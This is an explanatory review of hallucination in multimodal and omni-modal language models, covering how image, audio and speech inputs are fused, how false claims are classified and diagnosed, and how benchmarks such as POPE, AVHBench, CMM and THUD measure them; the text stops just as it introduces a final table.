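# Hallucination in multimodal large language models: how combining images, sound and speech causes it, and how reward-based training is used to reduce it

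## How models take in pictures, sound and speech, and what counts as hallucination

A multimodal large language model is a language model that accepts images, video, sound or speech alongside text and, in most cases, answers in text. Each kind of input is a *modality*, and a model that takes text, vision and audio together is *omni-modal*. Such models describe photographs, answer questions about films and recordings, and hold spoken conversations. A characteristic error of these models is hallucination, in which they report things that the input does not contain. A model may describe a sink in a photograph that shows only a toilet, or a bark in a recording without one. Developers often try to reduce these errors in the last phase of training, in which they score a model's answers and make higher-scoring answers more likely. How well this works depends on where the false reports come from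 and what the score measures.

Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, illustrate the error with a street scene. A blue car and a woman walking a dog are in view, but the car and the dog are silent, and the only sound is the siren of an ambulance outside the frame. When asked to describe everything visible and audible, the model mentions a car engine and a barking dog and leaves out the siren. Selvakumar and colleagues also measured the effect in real videos by swapping their soundtracks. A second model, acting as judge, scored the descriptions against reference captions. For the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model from Alibaba, descriptions of the sound scored 60% with the original soundtrack and 23% with a swapped one.

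### From the clip to an answer

A language model works on *tokens*. In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word, and the model represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. Pictures and sound must also be converted into vectors before the model can use them. *OmniScope* (2026) lists the four parts of a typical omni-modal model: a vision encoder, an audio encoder, a projector (more often called an adapter) and the language model itself.

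An *encoder* is a neural network that turns a raw signal into vectors. The vision encoder takes a series of frames from the clip, cuts each frame into small patches and produces vectors for them, so that some vectors describe the dog and others the car. For sound, the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a design that first converts the waveform into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. The audio encoder then compresses the columns sixteenfold, so each audio token stands for about 160 milliseconds and the ten-second clip yields about 63 tokens. The same encoder handles speech, so if someone in the street shouted a warning, it would process the words as well as the siren.

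The vectors that come out of an encoder do not yet fit the language model, which takes vectors of a certain length and learned their meanings from text. An *adapter* is a small network that converts them. *Nemotron-Labs-Audio-Visual Flamingo* (Ghosh, Goel and colleagues, 2026), which presents a fully open model of this type, uses a two-layer network for vision and another for audio. After this step, a patch of the dog's fur and the word "dog" are vectors in the same space, and the language model can process both with the same layers.

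Omni-modal models usually group their tokens by time. *OmniSIFT* (2026) follows Qwen2.5-Omni in using two-second blocks, so the street clip becomes five blocks, each containing its visual tokens and then its audio tokens. Qwen3.5-Omni also puts a timestamp in seconds, written as ordinary text, before each block. The user's question, such as "What do you hear?", comes after the blocks as text tokens.

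The whole sequence then passes through the layers of the language model, and each layer contains an operation called *attention*. For every token, attention computes a set of weights over the other tokens, and uses them to add a weighted mixture of those tokens' contents to the token's own vector. In the standard notation,

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V.

The model computes a query (a row of Q), a key (a row of K) and a value (a row of V) from each token's current vector. The product QKᵀ measures how well each query matches each key. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key, keeps the numbers in a manageable range, and the softmax turns them into weights that sum to one. The mask M sets the weight of every later token to zero, so information flows only forward through the sequence. In the street clip example, the question comes after the clip, so its tokens can use the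 picture and the siren, but the clip's tokens cannot use the question. Within each two-second block, the visual tokens come before the audio tokens, so the audio tokens can use the picture from that block, but the visual tokens can use sound only from earlier blocks.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the calculation for the next. Suppose the answer so far is "I hear a" and the audio tokens make "siren" more likely. The visual tokens may make "dog" more likely, and so may the model's *language prior*, its tendency to continue with whatever is likely from text alone. These influences are combined in one list of probabilities, and nothing in the calculation ensures that a word after "I hear" comes from the audio tokens.

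### Where the inputs combine

*Fusion* is the combining of information from several modalities inside the model. In the design above, it happens in the attention layers. Ghosh and colleagues also use the word for the earlier step of interleaving the tokens by time, but that step only puts the picture of the dog next to the sound of the siren. Neither vector changes until attention mixes them. *Towards LLM-Centric Multimodal Fusion* (2025), a survey, classifies designs as early, intermediate or hybrid fusion according to where the other modalities join the language model. A model that maps pictures and sound into the input space before the first layer uses early fusion, though the label doesn't specify which layers do most of the mixing.

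Some developers combine the streams at a different point. In *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026), vision and audio each pass through a small entry module of their own and then through one shared encoder, which does most of the processing before the signals reach the language model. *Training-Free Speech-Centric Omni Understanding with Frozen VLMs* (2026) connects no audio encoder to the language model. Instead, Whisper, a speech recognition program, writes a transcript with timestamps, and an unmodified image-language model reads it as text. This needs no extra training and works well for speech, but a transcript of the street clip would probably be empty because a siren has no words.

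The same clip also shows how the main families of models differ. An image-language model such as LLaVA or Qwen3-VL has only a vision encoder. It receives the car, the woman and the dog but no sound, so the only correct answer to a question about the sound is that it cannot tell. An audio-language model such as SALMONN or Qwen2-Audio receives the siren but no picture. It can still wrongly report a dog, but that error can come only from the sound itself or from the model's language prior. An omni-modal model such as Qwen2.5-Omni receives both streams, so its input contains the evidence for the right answer. If it still reports a bark, the picture may have prompted the error, which is then called *cross-modal hallucination*.

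### How developers train these models

Training usually runs through four stages.

1. Language pretraining. The model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Its language prior starts here, before it has processed a single picture or sound.

2. Alignment of each encoder. Developers attach the encoders and teach the adapters to translate. For Qwen3.5-Omni, the Qwen team kept the language model fixed and trained the vision and audio sides separately, the adapters first and the encoders afterwards. They then trained all parts together on roughly 4 trillion tokens. Video with its sound made up 0.29 trillion of these, about 7%, so most of the material never required the model to relate a picture to a sound. The order can be more lopsided. In *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), the vision adapter came first, then a long phase of full training centred on vision, and the audio encoder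 joined last, through a light adapter that learned from speech recognition alone. Speech recognition gives an adapter practice in carrying words. It gives little practice with sirens.

3. Instruction tuning. The model learns from examples that pair an input and a request with a model answer, and training raises the probability of that answer token by token. This turns a text predictor into something that responds to questions.

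4. Preference or reward training. The model produces answers of its own, or receives several candidates, and feedback on their quality adjusts it further.

The fourth stage exists because the third, instruction tuning, trains the model by imitation. *A Survey on Post-Training of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the instruction-tuning objective cannot fully judge whether a response is faithful to the evidence. For the street clip, a description with an invented bark can match the reference answer in nearly every word, and imitation treats the two wrong words much like any other small deviation.

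A reward is a number that a person, a program or another model gives to a finished answer. Training then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and those like the low-scoring ones less likely. The model learns only what the number measures, so if graders like vivid descriptions and never check them against a video's soundtrack, the model will more often describe sounds that aren't there, such as a dog barking.

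Direct preference optimization (DPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) are both common in this field. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, while GRPO scores each sampled answer against others to the same question. Neither method is in itself a fix for hallucination. The final reward stage of Qwen3.5-Omni, for instance, targeted unwanted language switching, an inconsistent persona and failures to follow instructions over long conversations.

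### What counts as hallucination

In *OmniHallu*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) count an output as hallucinated if it contains any claim that the input contradicts or does not support, whether the input is images, video or audio. From the street clip, one can derive "a dog is in view" and "a siren sounds" but not "a dog barks". One such unsupported claim is enough, even if the rest of the description is accurate, so Yang and colleagues split each answer into separate claims and check them one by one.

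People can apply the definition fairly consistently. Three annotators reviewed each sample of the *OmniHallu* test set, and their agreement was 0.89 for images, 0.86 for video and 0.83 for audio, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Yang and colleagues still discarded about 24% of the initial samples because the annotators disagreed.

Definitions differ on whether unsupported claims count as hallucinations. If the model writes that the woman is walking the dog home, and the clip neither confirms nor refutes this, the claim is a hallucination under Yang and colleagues' definition. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sorts claims into true, false and unknown, and counts only the false ones as hallucinations. The broader definition seems better for descriptions of recordings, because a user who has not watched the clip cannot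 tell that the destination is a guess.

Liu and colleagues also argue that before calling an output a hallucination, one should state what decides the truth, what the model had access to, and which source prevails in a conflict. This matters more with two streams than with one. If a video shows a silent dog, "There is a dog" is correct about the picture but has no support in the soundtrack. Which source counts has to depend on the question. For "What do you hear?" the *designated modality* is sound, so the visible dog is not evidence of a bark.

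A false claim about the world is a different error from misreporting the clip. Suppose the model reports the dog correctly and adds that dogs descend from foxes. The added claim is false, but no frame of the clip bears on it, and a better audio encoder would not correct it. Usage varies, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses one definition for conflicts with outside knowledge and conflicts with the input. A true statement can also be a hallucination. For example, "a paramedic is sitting in the ambulance" is very likely true, but it is still a hallucination if the model presents it as something the clip shows.

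Reasoning errors are harder to separate from hallucinations. Suppose the siren starts at second two and stops at second nine, and the model gives both times correctly but concludes that the siren lasts five seconds. The mistake is in the subtraction. But the clip doesn't support the conclusion either, so a checker who looks only at the final answer will count it as a hallucination, like the invented bark. *HalluScope* (2026) counts errors of logic, calculation and knowledge as "reasoning-level" hallucinations, separate from "perception-level" ones. Anyone who compares hallucination rates across papers has to check how each one defines the term.

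The last error to distinguish from hallucination is *missed detection*, as when a recording contains a siren but the model says it doesn't. *Two Causes, Not One* (Si, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls this an omission hallucination and gives the example of a photograph in which a person holds a spoon and the model denies that there is one. Strictly, this fits Yang and colleagues' definition, because the denial contradicts the input. But it is useful to count missed detections separately from inventions, because a remedy can reduce one and increase the other, which a single error rate would hide. Si and colleagues tested visual contrastive decoding, a technique that compares a model's predictions for the original picture with those for a distorted copy, on LLaVA-v1.5-7B. The model overlooked fewer objects but invented notably more.

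This definition does not count omissions as hallucinations. The description "A woman walks a dog past a blue car" leaves out the siren, the only sound in the clip, but makes no unsupported claim. A model can therefore lower its hallucination count by saying less.

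## Identifying the kind of hallucination

The same false sentence can have several causes, which call for different remedies. A better audio encoder might help if a model reports a bark in the street clip because it mistakes the siren for a howl, but it may make no difference if the model reports the bark because a dog is in view. The model's output is "A dog is barking" in both cases, so telling the causes apart requires changing the input and asking again.

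### A sorting procedure

The procedure handles one claim at a time.

1. Decide what the claim concerns: something seen, a sound, or words spoken. "A dog is barking" concerns a sound, even though the dog is visible.

2. Turn the claim into a neutral question, such as "Is a dog barking?", and ask it four times: with picture and sound, with sound only, with picture only, and with no media at all.

3. Compare the answers. A claim that disappears when the picture is removed is a cross-modal hallucination. A claim that survives with the sound alone, but not with the question alone, is a perception error. A claim that survives with all media removed comes from the language prior.

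4. Check whether the user's original question asserted something false. "How loud is the bark?" takes a bark for granted.

*Omni-Woodpecker* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four versions of the input to find errors that its method should correct. It defines a cross-modal conflict slightly more strictly than step 3 does. The designated modality alone must give a different answer from the full input, and another modality alone must give the same answer as the full input. In the bark example, the picture alone must also produce a "yes".

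The table shows how to read the results for the street clip when the model has answered "yes" to "Is a dog barking?" with both inputs present.

| Sound only | Picture only | Question only | Likely kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | no | cross-modal: the visible dog prompts the bark |
| yes | no | no | perception error: the model misreads the siren |
| yes | yes | yes | language prior |
| yes | yes | no | unclear: either input is enough |
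| no | no | no | unclear: only the combination produces the claim |

The example description from Selvakumar and colleagues contains three errors: it reports a bark and a car engine, and it omits the siren. The bark most likely belongs in the first row, since nothing in a siren suggests a dog. The engine is harder to place. It could come from the blue car in view, but sirens usually occur in traffic, so a model given only the sound might also report an engine. The missing siren is a missed detection, and the same runs can help identify its cause. If the model reports the siren from the sound alone but omits it when the picture is added, the picture is interfering. If it misses the siren in both runs, the fault is in its perception of the sound.

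In *Mitigating Cross-Modal Hallucinations by Correcting Modality Misrouting in Omnimodal LLMs*, Mi, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that reports a meow when a cat is visible but the sound is ducks quacking. To test whether the competing modality causes such errors, they collected wrong answers from two omni-modal models and asked the questions again without that modality. This corrected 52.9% to 74.4% of the errors on one set of test questions, CMM, and 31.9% to 46.2% on another, AVHBench. Most of the AVHBench errors remained, so the competing modality can't have been their only cause. The percentages may also overstate the interference somewhat, because any change to a wrong answer on a yes-or-no question makes it right.

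### Where the procedure is ambiguous

If either of two causes is enough to produce a claim, removing only one leaves the claim in place. For example, if the picture and the siren can each lead the model to report an "engine", the sound-only run suggests a perception error, and only the picture-only run reveals the second cause. It is better to record both causes, since fixing only one would leave the error rate for that claim unchanged.

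Removing an input also changes the task. With the soundtrack deleted, the correct answer to "Is a dog barking?" is that one cannot tell, but with a silent soundtrack it is "no". A checker should therefore state whether the soundtrack was deleted or silent. In *HalluPrism*, Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty (2026) found a related problem with blank images. They tested four image-language models on about 58,000 examples and computed three scores for each answer. In 99.7% of cases, the highest score was the one for how much confidence the model kept when a blank image replaced the picture. A model can be equally confident in a different answer, so this score alone cannot show that nearly every answer came from the language prior. A checker should test whether the model still makes the same claim.

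Prakash and colleagues also deliberately damaged the picture, the language input or the link between the two, and checked whether the corresponding score changed most. It did in only 18 of 48 checks: 11 of 16 for the picture, 2 of 16 for language and 5 of 16 for the link. Their evidence covers only images, but it is a reason to treat the table's labels as descriptions of how an answer behaves, not proof of what happens inside the model. Swapping pictures and soundtracks between clips gives a stronger test.

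Some claims have no single designated modality. For "The woman in the red coat is shouting", the model needs the picture to identify the coat, the sound to detect the shout, and both to match the shout to the woman. If either input is removed, the question has no answer, so the removal runs cannot be used to identify the kind of hallucination.

### False premises

A question can itself contain the false claim. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict*, give the example of a photograph of a surfing dog and the question "What color is the ball?" There is no ball, but a model may answer that it is green. They define three kinds of conflict between text and image. In an object conflict, the text mentions something that is not in the image, or Obj(T) ⊈ Obj(V), where Obj(T) and Obj(V) are the sets of objects in the text and the image.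 In an attribute conflict, the object is in the image but has a different attribute, such as a green apple that is described as red in the text. In a relationship conflict, the objects match but their arrangement differs, such as a cat that is on the table in the text and on the floor in the image.

The question-only run can't distinguish a false premise from the language prior, because both can cause hallucination without any media. Rewording the question separates them. In *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, Seth, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models about absent sounds, both directly and in questions that presupposed the sound. Given a recording of ocean waves, Gemini 3 Pro correctly denied that seagulls were audible, but described them when asked how far away they seemed. When the absent sounds were chosen at random, it accepted them in 10.9% of direct questions and 59.7% of questions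 that presupposed them. The figures rose to 22.0% and 71.1% for sounds that would fit the scene, so a false premise and a plausible guess can together cause more hallucination than either alone.

*Senses Wide Shut* (Nguyen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice a false premise about a small detail. It changed one detail in questions about film scenes, such as a maroon shirt to a blue one or a string melody to a drumbeat, and included "the detail is incorrect" among the answers. Seven of eight open models chose that answer for at most 16.2% of the false visual details and 6.6% of the false sound details. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it for 94.0% of the false visual details and 48.6% of the false sound details, but it answered only about half of the unaltered questions correctly, so some of its rejections probably reflect a general tendency to reject details, whether or not they are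 false.

A misleading premise can also be spoken. Seth and colleagues added a synthetic voice to recordings, with lines such as "Wait, I definitely heard a dog barking in the distance." When asked to describe all the sounds, Qwen2.5-Omni accepted the voice's claim in 94.6% of cases where the sound it mentioned suited the scene. Removing the picture can't separate the misleading words from the evidence against them, because both are in the soundtrack. A checker has to remove the voice instead.

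### Errors about pictures and sounds

Once the cause is clear, it helps to record what the claim gets wrong. Errors about pictures usually involve objects, attributes, relations or written text. A model may add a bicycle to the street, call the blue car red, put the dog in front of the woman when it is behind her, or misread a shop sign. Prakash and colleagues use a simple extra check for relations, asking whether a traffic cone is to the left of a car, then whether it is to the right. A model that answers "yes" both times may have recognised the cone and the car, but it has not worked out their positions. Misread text is a separate category in practice because the language prior can supply a likely word for a blurred one. *HalluScope* includes text reading among its five task categories and distinguishes 12 types of image error.

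Hallucinations about sound mainly concern whether the sound exists, what made it and when it occurred. *Noise-Aware In-Context Learning for Hallucination Mitigation in ALLMs* (2026) lists wrong attributes, wrong sources or materials, fabricated events and "prior-driven" claims. The last category describes a cause rather than a kind of content, so a fabricated bark could count as both a fabricated event and a prior-driven claim. Labelling each error separately for content and cause avoids this overlap. *HalluAudio* (2026) adds mistakes about the order, timing and measurable properties of sounds.

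Timing errors are easy to overlook because the sound is actually in the clip. In *When Vision Speaks for Sound*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) shifted soundtracks earlier or later than the picture, and Qwen3-Omni classified 98% of the shifted clips as synchronised.

### Errors about speech

Speech carries words, a voice and a meaning, and a model can get one of these right and the others wrong.

The best-documented case of **invented words** is OpenAI's Whisper. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) ran Whisper large-v3 on 1,810 clips without speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. The model wrote words for 61.9% of the 42 clips of room tone, 89.9% of the 1,168 clips of other sounds and 97.0% of the 600 music clips. If a lone full stop also counts as output, the rate is 100% in all three groups.

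Other published rates are much lower, mainly because they describe different audio or count different things. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites two of them. Barański and colleagues found in 2025 that the same version produced text for 40.3% of non-speech inputs. Koenecke and colleagues found in 2024 that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts of recorded speech contained unsupported content, and about 38% of those cases were potentially harmful or misleading. Rates were higher in recordings with long pauses. In Zolkepli's search for failures, the rate depended heavily on the choice of audio. Repetition loops or words without speech appeared in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, which consists of noisy YouTube audio, but in only 0.41% of those from GigaSpeech, whose clips are cut to the speech.

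Zolkepli attributes the invented text to the language prior. Whisper's decoder is a language model that generates text from the audio, and when the audio contains little evidence, it continues with likely sentences. A silent clip is in effect a removal test, so this explanation agrees with step 3 of the procedure.

Models also invent words when transcribing real speech. For *HALAS* (2026), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues had annotators listen to 3,611 clips from business calls and mark transcribed text with no phonetic match in the audio. This separates an invented "thank you" from a misheard word, which is a perception error. Across seven transcription models, 21.4% to 43.8% of the transcripts contained a hallucination. Barański and colleagues chose clips on which the models disagreed, so these rates don't represent everyday use. On average, ten stock phrases per model made up 55% of the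 hallucinations.

Training can make a model invent fewer words, but it can also make the model miss real speech. One Malay version of Whisper, whose training included non-speech audio, wrote words on only 16.7% of the room-tone clips, but it recovered only 41.1% of the phrases actually spoken, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. Zolkepli trained models on clips without speech and on clips in which a synthetic voice speaks the same stock phrases. The best of these models wrote words on 2.4% of the room-tone clips and recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases.

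Omni-modal models make similar errors. *MECAT* (2025) gives the responses of several models to two audio clips without speech. For one clip, Qwen2.5-Omni 7B reported the sentence "I'm going to go ahead and do that", while Qwen3-Omni-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported no speech in either. Two clips are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that Qwen2.5-Omni can invent speech with no person in view.

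*OMNIDPO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a video whose soundtrack contains only a bus engine and a horn. Asked whether the people in it were making sounds, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B answered that they were talking. The picture probably caused the error, but the model might have invented speech without it, and only a test with the sound alone could rule that out. Chen and colleagues report this as a single case. The closest measured rate comes from Wen and colleagues, who muted videos of accidents. Five of the six omni-modal models they tested invented a matching soundtrack for more than 80% of the videos. Their count covers any sound, so the rate for speech alone could be quite different.

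**Wrong speaker.** A model may transcribe a sentence correctly but assign it to the wrong person. *Who Says What* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Omni often does this in conversations, and that drawing a red box around the active speaker helps. According to *Uncovering Ordinal-Matching Bias in Audio-Visual LLMs* (2026), models tend to match the first utterance to the first visible person, the second to the second and so on, instead of using lip movements. In audio-only recordings, the language prior can also cause this error. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026) warns that models may assign a sentence to the person who would plausibly say it rather than the person whose voice it is.

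**Wrong meaning.** A model can transcribe speech correctly and still misjudge how the words relate to the picture. *SVHalluc* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with cooking videos. Qwen3-Omni transcribed the narration with a word error rate of about 9%, but it accepted roughly nine in ten pairs in which the narration came from a different video. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 93.1% of all pairs correctly, so the task is solvable. Models also confused what a speaker mentioned with what was happening at that moment, as when a cook talks about grilling while still cutting dough.

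Sound can interfere with how a model interprets the picture. Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3-Omni whether certain events were visible, including false ones that combined an action from the narration with an object on screen, or an object from the narration with an action on screen. The model answered 74.3% of these questions correctly with the sound and 87.1% without it.

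## Choosing a benchmark and reading its scores

Developers measure how often a model hallucinates with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of inputs and questions with known answers. Each benchmark covers only some errors, so a model that rarely invents objects in photographs may still falsely report a bark whenever a dog appears. Scores can also be misread, because two papers can use the same word for opposite errors.

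### Image benchmarks

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR, an early measure of hallucination in image descriptions, in 2018. A program searches each description for the names of 80 common kinds of object and compares them with human annotations of the picture. It then computes two rates:

CHAIRᵢ = mentions of absent objects / all object mentions

CHAIRₛ = descriptions that mention an absent object / all descriptions

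Short descriptions tend to lower both CHAIR scores. "A woman walks a dog past a car" names three objects, and if all three are present, it scores zero. A longer description might name nine objects correctly and add a bicycle that isn't there. Its CHAIRᵢ is 10%, even though it correctly names three times as many objects. Training that only shortens descriptions can therefore improve CHAIR scores, so a fair comparison also reports the descriptions' length and how many of the objects in the picture they mention. AMBER, from 2023, includes a measure of the objects mentioned, called "coverage", and yes-or-no questions about objects, attributes and relations.

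POPE, also from 2023, consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" Half concern objects that are present. The absent objects are chosen at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or from those that often appear together with something in the picture. POPE takes its answers from the labels of an older image collection, COCO, and some of those labels are wrong. If an annotator overlooked a small dog, a model that correctly answers "yes" is marked wrong. In *RePOPE* (2025), Neuhaus and Hein labelled the images again, and the corrected answers changed the ranking of models. A difference of about a point between two high POPE scores is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than the other.

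Two other image benchmarks use different formats. MMHal-Bench has 96 open questions, and GPT-4 grades the answers from 0 to 6. With so few questions, changing one grade can move the hallucination rate by about one percentage point. HallusionBench includes questions asked about both an original picture and an edited one that changes the correct answer. A model that answers from memory gives the same answer for both pictures, so it gets one wrong.

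Developers still use these five benchmarks to compare training methods for image-language models, but none of them contains sound. Simple questions about visible objects have also become easy for strong models. When Leng, Xing and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o on silent video clips in *The Curse of Multi-Modalities*, it recognised 97% of the objects that were present and rejected 94% of those that weren't.

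### Existence questions about sound

The benchmark that Leng and colleagues built, CMM, has 1,200 clips in six groups of 200. Each clip comes with two questions, such as "Did you hear a dog barking in the audio?" One concerns something present and the other something absent. CMM reports the two halves separately:

Perception accuracy = correct "yes" answers / questions whose true answer is "yes"

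Hallucination resistance = correct "no" answers / questions whose true answer is "no"

Subtracting perception accuracy from 100% gives the share of missed detections. Subtracting hallucination resistance from 100% gives the *false-yes rate*, the share of questions about absent things that the model answers "yes".

One of the six groups contains only audio. On it, Qwen2-Audio had a perception accuracy of 98.5% but a hallucination resistance of 34.5%, so it wrongly answered "yes" for about two in three absent sounds. SALMONN did so for 41%. Many of these questions are hard because Leng and colleagues chose absent sounds that often accompany the ones present. For example, a clip may contain a whimpering dog, and the model is asked whether the dog barks. A wrong "yes" can come from confusing the two similar sounds or from expecting a bark.

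Existence questions also prompt the model to check whether something is present, which users' questions often don't do. In tests by Seth and colleagues, Audio Flamingo 3 accepted 1.9% of randomly chosen absent sounds when asked directly whether they were present and 87.1% when the question presupposed them. For Qwen3-Omni, the figures were 22.6% and 76.3%. Audio Flamingo 3 looks far more reliable than Qwen3-Omni on the direct questions but somewhat less reliable on the presupposing ones, so a low rate of false "yes" answers to existence questions is weak evidence that a model will be reliable in ordinary conversation.

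### Sound with vision

*AVHBench* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2024) tests both directions of cross-modal hallucination. For the street clip, the questions would be "Is the dog making sound in the audio?" and "Is the ambulance visible in the video?" The correct answer to both is "no".

Every object in the questions about sound is visible, whether or not it makes a noise, and every object in the questions about the picture is audible, whether or not it is visible. A model that answers from the wrong input will therefore say "yes" every time. Because "yes" is the correct answer to half of the questions, the model will score 50%, the same as guessing.

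The benchmark uses 2,136 clips from two existing video collections. In 1,030 of them, Kim and colleagues replaced the soundtrack with one from another video. Software tagged the visible objects, GPT-4 sorted the contents of each clip by whether they were seen, heard or both, and human annotators corrected the results. There are 2,290 questions about the sound, 1,136 about the picture and 1,876 about whether the two belong together.

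*MoD-DPO* (Chaubey, Pang and Soleymani, 2026) gives scores for newer models before any corrective training. Qwen3-Omni reported a sound for 42% of the objects that were visible but silent, and reported seeing 19% of the objects that were audible but out of view, so images misled it much more often than sounds did. It missed 5% of the real sounds and 14% of the objects in view.

The fourth task in AVHBench is to describe everything seen and heard, and it has 1,106 reference descriptions. Kim and colleagues scored the models' descriptions with METEOR and CIDEr, which measure how much the wording overlaps with the reference, and with GAVIE, in which GPT-4 grades accuracy. Among six models, OneLLM had the second-highest CIDEr score but the lowest GAVIE score. Inventing a dog's bark adds only a word or two to a description, so overlap in wording is a poor measure of hallucination.

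CMM tests some of the same things. In its "visual dominance" group, a man talks about a woodworking project with a hammer in view, and the question is whether the hammer can be heard. In its "audio dominance" group, thunder is audible but no lightning is visible. The "language dominance" group has videos that contradict common sense, such as a black banana or fish flying through the air. Another group covers sights and sounds that often occur together, such as trees and birdsong.

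Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 2024, had a hallucination resistance of 34.0% for visual dominance and 82.0% for audio dominance. Chaubey and colleagues report 60.0% and 67.0% for Qwen3-Omni. Qwen3-Omni's false-yes rate for visual dominance is therefore 40%, close to the 42% on the corresponding AVHBench task.

The groups are named after suspected causes. The score alone isn't enough to confirm a cause, so a developer still has to repeat the question with each input removed in turn.

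### Speech with vision

AVHBench and CMM mostly concern noises such as barks and sirens, while SVHalluc covers speech. Zhang and colleagues built its 2,405 questions, which span six tasks, from YouCook2, an existing collection of cooking videos.

Three of the tasks concern content. The model has to say whether the narration describes the video at all, whether an object mentioned in the narration is visible, and whether a certain event is visible. The other three concern time. The model has to say whether the narrated event is happening now, whether it belongs to the past, present or future, and what the cook is actually doing during the speech.

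For the questions about time, Zhang and colleagues used the start and end times already recorded in YouCook2. GPT wrote or filtered many of the items, and people checked them at the end.

Scores on SVHalluc need to be compared with guessing, because some questions have two options and others three. Guessing gives 50% on the tasks about content and about 40% on those about time. *PACD* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that an unmodified Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 77.5% on content and 46.2% on time. OmniVinci, another omni-modal model, scored 54.5% and 45.8%. Both models were only slightly better than guessing at relating speech to the moment when it occurred, which is not apparent from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's combined score of 64.7%.

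### Contradictory evidence

*C3PO* (Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can combine or choose between up to four inputs: video, audio, images and text. The benchmark has about 3,400 items, generated from 25 templates. In "composition" items, the model needs several inputs to find the answer. For example, a silent video shows a whole procedure, a narrator describes only the second half, and the model must name the steps the narrator left out. In "conflict" items, one input is misleading. For example, a video may show what caused an event while a voice confidently gives a different cause.

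Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 73.2% of the questions correctly, Qwen3-Omni 44.0% and human participants 88.6%. But the overall score combines very different abilities. On the 163 conflict items with all four inputs, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89.6% and Qwen3-Omni 15.6%. On the 47 hardest composition items, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 51.1%, though with so few items, each answer changes the score by about two percentage points.

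C3PO is less suitable for estimating how often a model hallucinates, because a wrong answer may reflect a missed detail or a faulty inference rather than an invention. The items are also largely synthetic. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the questions and the scripts for the missing inputs, other models generated the sound and images, and software filtered the results. Some questions that people got wrong may be faulty, and Gemini models may have an advantage because a Gemini model wrote the questions.

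### Shifted, muted and swapped soundtracks

In most ordinary videos, the sound is predictable from the picture, as with a barking dog or a falling object, so a model can describe the soundtrack correctly without using it. For example, Wen and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 whether the sound of a man's fall was synchronised with the picture, but the interface they used passed on only the video frames. The model answered that the impact sound lined up with the fall and that any offset was probably under 0.2 seconds, when the sound actually came 2.39 seconds late.

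A benchmark can expose such guesses with *conflict clips*, in which picture and sound support different answers. For their THUD benchmark, Wen and colleagues altered the soundtracks of accident videos in three ways. "Shift" moves the sound about two seconds earlier or later, "Mute" replaces it with silence, and "Swap" replaces it with the sound of another video. They kept only events with a clear moment of impact and an audible sound, and discarded swaps in which the new sound was obviously unrelated or too similar to the original.

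The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each altered version next to that for the original clips in the same task. These scores are from May 2026, before any training on altered clips. Wen and colleagues also used altered clips to train a model.

| Model | Timing: original | Shifted | Presence of sound: original | Muted | Matching sound: original | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
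| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.9 | 46.5 | 100.0 | 13.4 | 93.6 | 18.3 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 83.8 | 13.7 | 100.0 | 19.0 | 95.8 | 4.9 |
| Nemotron-3-Omni | 35.9 | 26.8 | 66.2 | 4.2 | 88.7 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 100.0 | 1.4 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 75.4 | 37.3 |
| Ming-Omni-2.0 | 54.2 | 20.1 | 95.7 | 54.9 | 90.1 | 15.5 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.9 | 9.9 | 99.3 | 2.1 | 89.4 | 15.3 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly judged whether sound was present in every original clip but in only 13.4% of the muted ones, and Qwen3-Omni's accuracy fell from 95.1% to zero. A model that always describes some sound would score 100% on the originals and zero on the muted clips, so high scores on the originals are almost no evidence that a model can detect sound. The same problem affects timing, where Qwen3-Omni was right about all the original clips because it called nearly every clip synchronised.

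Wen and colleagues summarise each model by its average drop in score from original to altered clips. The two scores are more useful than the drop, because a low score on the original clips can make the drop small. This is partly why Nemotron-3-Omni has the smallest drop, 46.6 percentage points.

The wording of the questions probably raises the error rate on muted clips. The instruction "Describe the audio you hear in this video" implies that there is something to hear, and Seth and colleagues showed how much this kind of presupposition can matter. Asking "Is there any sound?" about the same clips would help separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the picture.

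The swapped clips have a different problem. Models were asked to describe what they saw and heard, but weren't told that the two might not match. A model might accurately describe both the fall and the unrelated sound and still be marked wrong for not mentioning the mismatch, so a low score on these clips may include some correct descriptions.

These scores apply to the versions tested. A newer model needs its own run, with the original and altered clips side by side.

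### Matching the benchmark to the error

The table lists a suggested first benchmark for each kind of error and what to add to it, since most have a gap that a second test can fill.

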